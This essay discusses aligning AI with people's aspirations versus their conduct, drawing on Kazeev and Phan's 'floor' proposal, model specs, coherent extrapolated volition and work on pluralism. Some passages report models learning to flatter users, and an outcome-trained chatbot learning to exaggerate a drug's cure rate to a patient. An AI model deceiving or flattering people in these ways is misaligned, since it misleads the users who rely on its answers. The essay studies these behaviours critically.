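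Models avoided harm in 83% of bookings when one option was swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii, but in only 1% when it was a marine park in Orlando. Avoidance was more common for activities where a larger share of public discussion concerns animal welfare (a correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios). The models seem to have learned which practices people object to and which they take for granted. If they were applying a principle about captive animals, they should have treated the two attractions much alike. Tourists, too, say in surveys that they care about animals but still buy tickets. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that models trained on human text may have inherited this gap between what people say and what they do.

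### Whose ideals the documents hold

Bai and colleagues chose the principles for the first version of Constitutional AI informally, for research, and thought a wider group should eventually help choose them. The current documents are far more careful, but the companies still write them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers and list several Claude models among the authors. Those models had learned from Anthropic's earlier principles, so their views are not independent. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits that OpenAI and developers set.

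Anthropic has once trained a model on principles chosen by the public. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Roughly half of the ideas in the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's list was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias on a standard test.

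OpenAI has gone further in asking for reactions. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* mentions a pilot study with more than 1,000 users in early 2025. Later that year, OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people in different countries, found that they mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and changed parts of it in response to the disagreements. With the October 2026 version, it again asked the public where they would make different trade-offs.

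Agreement with a document is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly everyone can approve of honesty and care, but people are likely to disagree about which should give way when a dying man asks about his chances. The surveys also asked for opinions, and few respondents would have seen the arguments on both sides or lived with the results. By the definition used for the news reader, most of this agreement reflects stated ideals, and the companies don't yet know how much of it would hold up on reflection.

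Public input also leaves open whose wishes count in a given conversation. In Seville, the user wanted a spectacle, the second travel company wanted to spare animals, and the model's maker had trained it to serve both. The model booked the flamenco show more often after the company asked for it. OpenAI's order of authority would usually support that choice, because it ranks the travel company's instructions above the user's, but nobody had asked the user whether they would have preferred the bullfight.

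## The proposal to align AI with aspirations, and the objections

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that some requirements should bind an AI whatever the tourist in Seville, the travel company or the rest of the population wants. They wrote the paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, the research programme that tries to make AI represent people's differing values, and they consider that programme dangerous as a main goal. Their argument has five steps:

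1. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but in the moment they reward answers that agree with them.
2. A model trained on that approval learns to flatter and mislead.
3. Values that people hold steadily can also do damage. Where most people tolerate bribery, a model that shares their view will help them pay bribes.
4. Developers should therefore train models to be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Kazeev and Phan call these requirements a floor.
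5. Above the floor, models should adapt to local customs and to legitimate disagreements, such as how far adults should rely on their families in old age.

### Whether people's values do the damage

The shopping chatbot and the flattering version of GPT-4o support the first two steps, but show only that immediate approval is a poor target. The shoppers' second ratings were also preferences, and training the chatbot on simulated ratings of that kind made it more honest. Kazeev and Phan accept that it is an improvement to ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They object that people's existing beliefs still influence their answers, and that accuracy should depend on reality rather than on anyone's preference.

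The third step must also rule out considered values, and the evidence for it is mixed. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but a person can believe that and hate it. They also report that 54% of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services, which is evidence of conduct rather than values. The closest evidence of values is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon called accepting a bribe "never justifiable".

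Their figures on children even show the opposite. About 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, but only about 30% of adults think raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A model that followed most adults' beliefs would therefore be gentler than one that copied their behavior.

Kazeev and Phan also describe how values and institutions can keep each other in place. If everyone believes the system is rigged, nobody starts a business that depends on trusting strangers, and the belief stays true. An AI that fluently repeats the belief would help preserve it. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from economic history, including a study that found lower trust today among descendants of populations heavily exposed to the African slave trades. They have no experiment showing that a chatbot strengthens such beliefs, or that one built on their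 floor weakens them.

### Where aspirations become external standards

Kazeev and Phan describe the floor as "what humans aspire to when reflecting on the AI they would actually want". That sounds like reflective endorsement. But they defend each requirement by pointing to something outside people's wishes:

| Requirement | What it answers to |
|---|---|
| Competence | Results on measures chosen in advance, such as whether a business survives |
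| Factual accuracy | Reality, tested by forecasts and by whether confidence matches results |
| Honesty | The model's own estimate of what is true |
| Lawfulness | Whether rules apply predictably and to everyone |

Kazeev and Phan would forbid a model to deceive people even if everyone were fully informed and approved of the deception, so "aspiration" here no longer means what a person endorses.

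External standards such as accuracy, honesty and legality do little to close the gap between how people act and what they aspire to. Competence needs a goal, and Kazeev and Phan let the user set it. If a man wants to text his former girlfriend at one in the morning, a competent assistant could help him write an accurate, honest and lawful message. These standards don't require it to favor a conflicting goal he stated at breakfast. A feed of true gossip would also meet them.

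The floor also permits more than Kazeev and Phan want. They expect it to stop an AI from endorsing caste segregation or misogyny. But they also say that values about gender roles have no external benchmark, and under their rule such a value is a legitimate disagreement unless it requires inaccuracy, dishonesty, incompetence or lawbreaking. A man can believe that wives should obey their husbands without making a false factual claim. To exclude his view, they need a moral premise, such as that women and men have equal standing, which is not among their four requirements.

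Lawfulness doesn't establish that premise. Sixty-seven countries criminalise consensual gay sex, according to a report they cite, and a government could enforce such a law predictably and on everyone. They acknowledge that laws can be unjust and treat this as a separate problem, but their answer mostly concerns laws that force a model to state falsehoods.

### Lying for someone's own good

Training on outcomes instead of approval creates a new reason to deceive people, as Kazeev and Phan point out themselves. Suppose a drug cures 40% of the people who take it every day and nobody who skips doses. A patient asks a chatbot about it, and what he hears affects how carefully he takes it (the numbers are invented):

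| What the chatbot tells him | Chance he takes it every day | Chance he recovers |
|---|---|---|
| It cures 40% of people | 50% | 20% |
| It cures 90% of people | 80% | 32% |
| It cures 40%, but only those who never miss a dose | 65% | 26% |

A model rewarded for recoveries would learn to tell the lie. Ratings given after the outcome might favour it too, since a patient who recovers may never find out that the chatbot exaggerated. Kazeev and Phan therefore make honesty a constraint. The model discards every dishonest answer, then picks the most effective of the rest, which here is the last one. It may choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor does, but it may not make things up. Refusing to answer always satisfies the constraints, so it is the fallback when no useful answer does. The full paper rules out lying however large the benefit, which their conference abstract leaves unclear because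 it lists competence alongside the three limits.

In this example, six fewer patients in every hundred recover when the chatbot is honest. Some of those six might have preferred the lie. But if patients knew that the chatbot exaggerated, they would stop believing its figures, and the lie would stop working. So people could, on reflection, endorse a strict rule of honesty even if they would welcome a particular lie. Honesty could then be justified by what people endorse as well as by an external standard.

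The rule is less strict in practice than it sounds, because Kazeev and Phan accept that customers will abandon an assistant that scolds them for wanting a sales pitch. They settle for a standard of integrity "deliberately held above the one prevailing in the surrounding society". Under this standard, the assistant may write a persuasive pitch but not a fake testimonial. Local habits can therefore influence how much spin a model allows, although Kazeev and Phan want the standard to tighten over time and never allow the model to assert what it believes to be false.

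### Commerce, democracy and culture

One objection is that companies will train for whatever users reward, so a model that puts the floor first will lose customers. Kazeev and Phan reply that AI companies already treat flattery as a defect, and that today's incentives may not last. The experiments on feeds and ratings offer some support for their reply, though neither measured a company's revenue. Readers chose articles picked to match their ideals less often but were slightly more eager to return, and hindsight training barely lowered the shopping chatbot's immediate ratings.

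Another objection is that people should decide collectively how AI behaves. Kazeev and Phan answer that majorities have often supported discrimination, so a fair procedure doesn't guarantee good norms. They add that ordinary RLHF isn't democratic either, because it follows the raters a company hires. Both points are right, but showing that the alternatives are flawed doesn't make the floor legitimate. Kazeev and Phan propose publishing each version of the floor with reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it, but they don't say who would decide whether a challenge succeeds.

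Kazeev and Phan reply to the charge that the floor is a Western product by arguing that its origin matters less than how it is tested. A forecast comes true or fails in any culture, and almost any goal is easier to reach with accurate information and predictable rules. This defence works best for accuracy. Judging competence requires deciding which results count, since a school that raises earnings may also weaken community ties. Kazeev and Phan leave such decisions to users and communities, so their proposal still relies on people's preferences to make them.

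### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out humanity's *volition*. This is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes agree. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B.

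Yudkowsky calls the boldness of an extrapolation its *distance*. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone opened it, so the distance is short. It is longer if he would need years of education to agree, and longest if he couldn't understand the conclusion at all. Distant wishes should have more power to stop things than to start them. If our far-future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them.

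Yudkowsky also objects to plans to give an AI a short list of moral principles. People have hundreds of drives, and an AI built on ten principles would ignore everything those principles left out. It might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their freedom. The designers might also have chosen the wrong principles. The same worry applies to Kazeev and Phan's floor of four requirements, though less strongly, because they leave most decisions above it to users.

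Their main objection to Yudkowsky's proposal is that it gives no answer until someone solves the whole problem of extrapolation, whereas developers can test accuracy today. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* limits the proposal to developers who are extremely confident they can align a very advanced AI with complicated targets. It was never a method for training chatbots. Yudkowsky's advice for ordinary helpfulness between people is much more cautious. He recommends doing only what a friend would readily agree to, and accepting the friend's decision if they have heard the argument and still disagree.

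### Representing everyone, or fitting a role

Pluralists argue that because people disagree, an average of their views can misrepresent nearly everyone, as the shared reward model for "respect" did. Kazeev and Phan summarise three versions of pluralism set out by Sorensen and colleagues. If asked whether parents should ever smack a child, an *Overton* model presents the range of reasonable views. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as the population does, so if 30% of people would answer yes, it answers yes 30% of the time. A *steerable* model adopts whichever perspective the user or community selects.

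Distributional answers are useful to a researcher who wants to predict survey results, but a parent who wants advice gets an answer picked almost at random. Kazeev and Phan welcome the Overton approach for legitimate disagreements, and Sorensen and colleagues would exclude hateful or unreasonable answers. The dispute is therefore mostly about where the limits on answers come from and how much they should rule out.

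Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the standards for an AI should depend on its job. In their view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person understand them and leaves the choice open. It can give a person's values priority over an immediate request, and it may refuse to harm others. They point out that RLHF raters already apply something like these standards, because they usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it.

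Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to agree on its standards. Kazeev and Phan worry that people with harmful values would agree on harmful standards. But the proposal doesn't rely on majorities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, for example, that copyright holders might have a veto over models that reproduce their work, and that developers might ask the people most exposed to a harm to judge it. Under such a rule, a child's objection to being hit could outweigh the views of most parents. This offers moral protection that the floor lacks, though someone would have to speak for the child and decide who else counts as affected.

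### Values that change during use

A company can also satisfy people by changing what they want. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that this influence is unavoidable, so developers should limit it. They propose that a system should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their long-term values, leave them still approving of what happened, and not worsen factual errors behind their preferences. When it is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open. It should also stay within a budget for how much it changes them:

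Σ d(θ_t, θ_t⁰) ≤ B

Here θ_t is what a person can be expected to want at time t if she uses the system, and θ_t⁰ is what she would want under some baseline, such as using a simpler system. The function d measures the difference, and B is the budget.

Suppose the news reader wants half of her feed to be gossip and would otherwise go on wanting that. A new feed raises the share she wants to 60%, 70% and then 80% over three weeks. The differences from 50% add up to 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 points, so a budget of 40 would have stopped the feed in the third week. Asking her at the end might reveal no problem, because she may be delighted with the result.

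An excellent history course could break the same limit. Kanwal and Tran suggest a different baseline for education, such as the influence of a human tutor, and concede that their framework can't determine which changes count as improvements. A very cautious developer could allow only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences a person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran expect this rule would often recommend doing nothing.

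In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose the more ambitious goal of AI that supports human flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships. They recognise that this could easily become paternalism. To guard against that, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals.

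The man consented to guidance when he gave his instruction at breakfast, whereas a company that stopped all its users from texting former partners after midnight would be imposing its own view. His consent still doesn't settle what the assistant should do when he withdraws it at one in the morning. He could decide in advance how easily he can change his mind, for example by asking for a ten-minute delay. That would respect both decisions better than letting the assistant guess which one is really his.

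### Which idealised self?

Any proposal that relies on reflection needs a standard for what kind of reflection counts. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealised version of that person would value it. Suppose an altruist learns that a novel containing no falsehoods or direct logical errors would turn him into an egoist. On this view, what is valuable for him may depend on whether his idealised self has read the novel.

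If the altruist's idealised self must have read the novel because it has all the information there is, that self may be nothing like him, and its values may depend on the order in which it learned things. The altruist could instead choose the procedure himself and leave the novel out. But his present views about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken, and other people might choose procedures that protect their own ignorance. Asking what procedure his idealised self would choose is circular. He would be glad he had read the novel if it converted him, but that wouldn't justify including it, because a brainwashed man might be just as pleased with his brainwashing.

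The experiments on Savage's rule, with their competing arguments, are a small, real example of this problem. Carlsmith allows that many procedures may agree on a good deal. None of his plausible idealised selves, for example, would devote their lives to eating bricks. Where these selves disagree, he treats them as advisers and thinks the actual person has to choose. A developer could apply this by training on judgements that several fair ways of reflecting all support and leaving the rest to the user.

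In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether a fully informed self could speak for the actual one. Sobel argued that the idealised self would have to experience life both as a monk and as a gambler to compare them, but that living one life changes how the other feels. The idealised self might also see an ordinary human life as we would see severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Rosati argued that so much information would change someone's personality, leaving the actual person with no clear reason to accept the idealised self's judgment. A common reply is to ask what the idealised self would want for the actual person in their actual circumstances. That makes the advice more relevant, but it still assumes that the idealised self cares about what matters to the actual person.

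These objections are more serious for Yudkowsky's proposal than for the experiments with drivers, shoppers and readers. The shopper, for example, only had to learn whether her television had 8K, which left her recognisably the same person.

### When conduct is wiser

Stating an ideal takes almost no effort and can make a person look good, but acting on it can require sacrifice, so people's conduct sometimes reflects knowledge that the ideal leaves out. Kazeev and Phan accept a version of this argument. They write that where a small elite exploits everyone else, distrust is accurate and trusting strangers is a liability.

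Layla, a hypothetical shopkeeper, sells furniture in a city where the courts never recover a debt. She says that a good business treats all customers alike and gives credit to anyone who signs a contract. In practice, she gives credit only to people her cousins vouch for. She buys sofas for €300 and sells them for €400.

| Terms | Share who pay what they owe | Average profit per sofa |
|---|---|---|
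| Full credit to strangers | 60% | −€60 |
| Full credit to people her cousins vouch for | 95% | €80 |
| Strangers pay half in advance and half later | 60% | €20 |

An assistant trained on Layla's stated ideal would lose her €60 on every sofa it sold to a stranger. If she saw these figures, she would probably endorse what she already does but still wish the courts worked. If the courts recovered half of the unpaid debts, she would receive 80% of what strangers owed and earn €20 a sofa by offering full credit, so following her ideal would make business sense.

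Copying her conduct has a drawback too. Honest strangers never get credit, and if every shop does the same, trust becomes even harder to build. An AI that copied her would also miss the option in the last row, because she has never tried asking for half in advance. An assistant with accurate figures could suggest it, so the floor's requirement of accuracy and competence helps her more here than either her ideal or her habits.

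Layla's conduct is worth learning from because she loses her own money when she makes a mistake, and she finds out within weeks. The reader on the train loses no money by spending twenty minutes on gossip, and she may not learn whether she wasted that time until she next talks to her sister.
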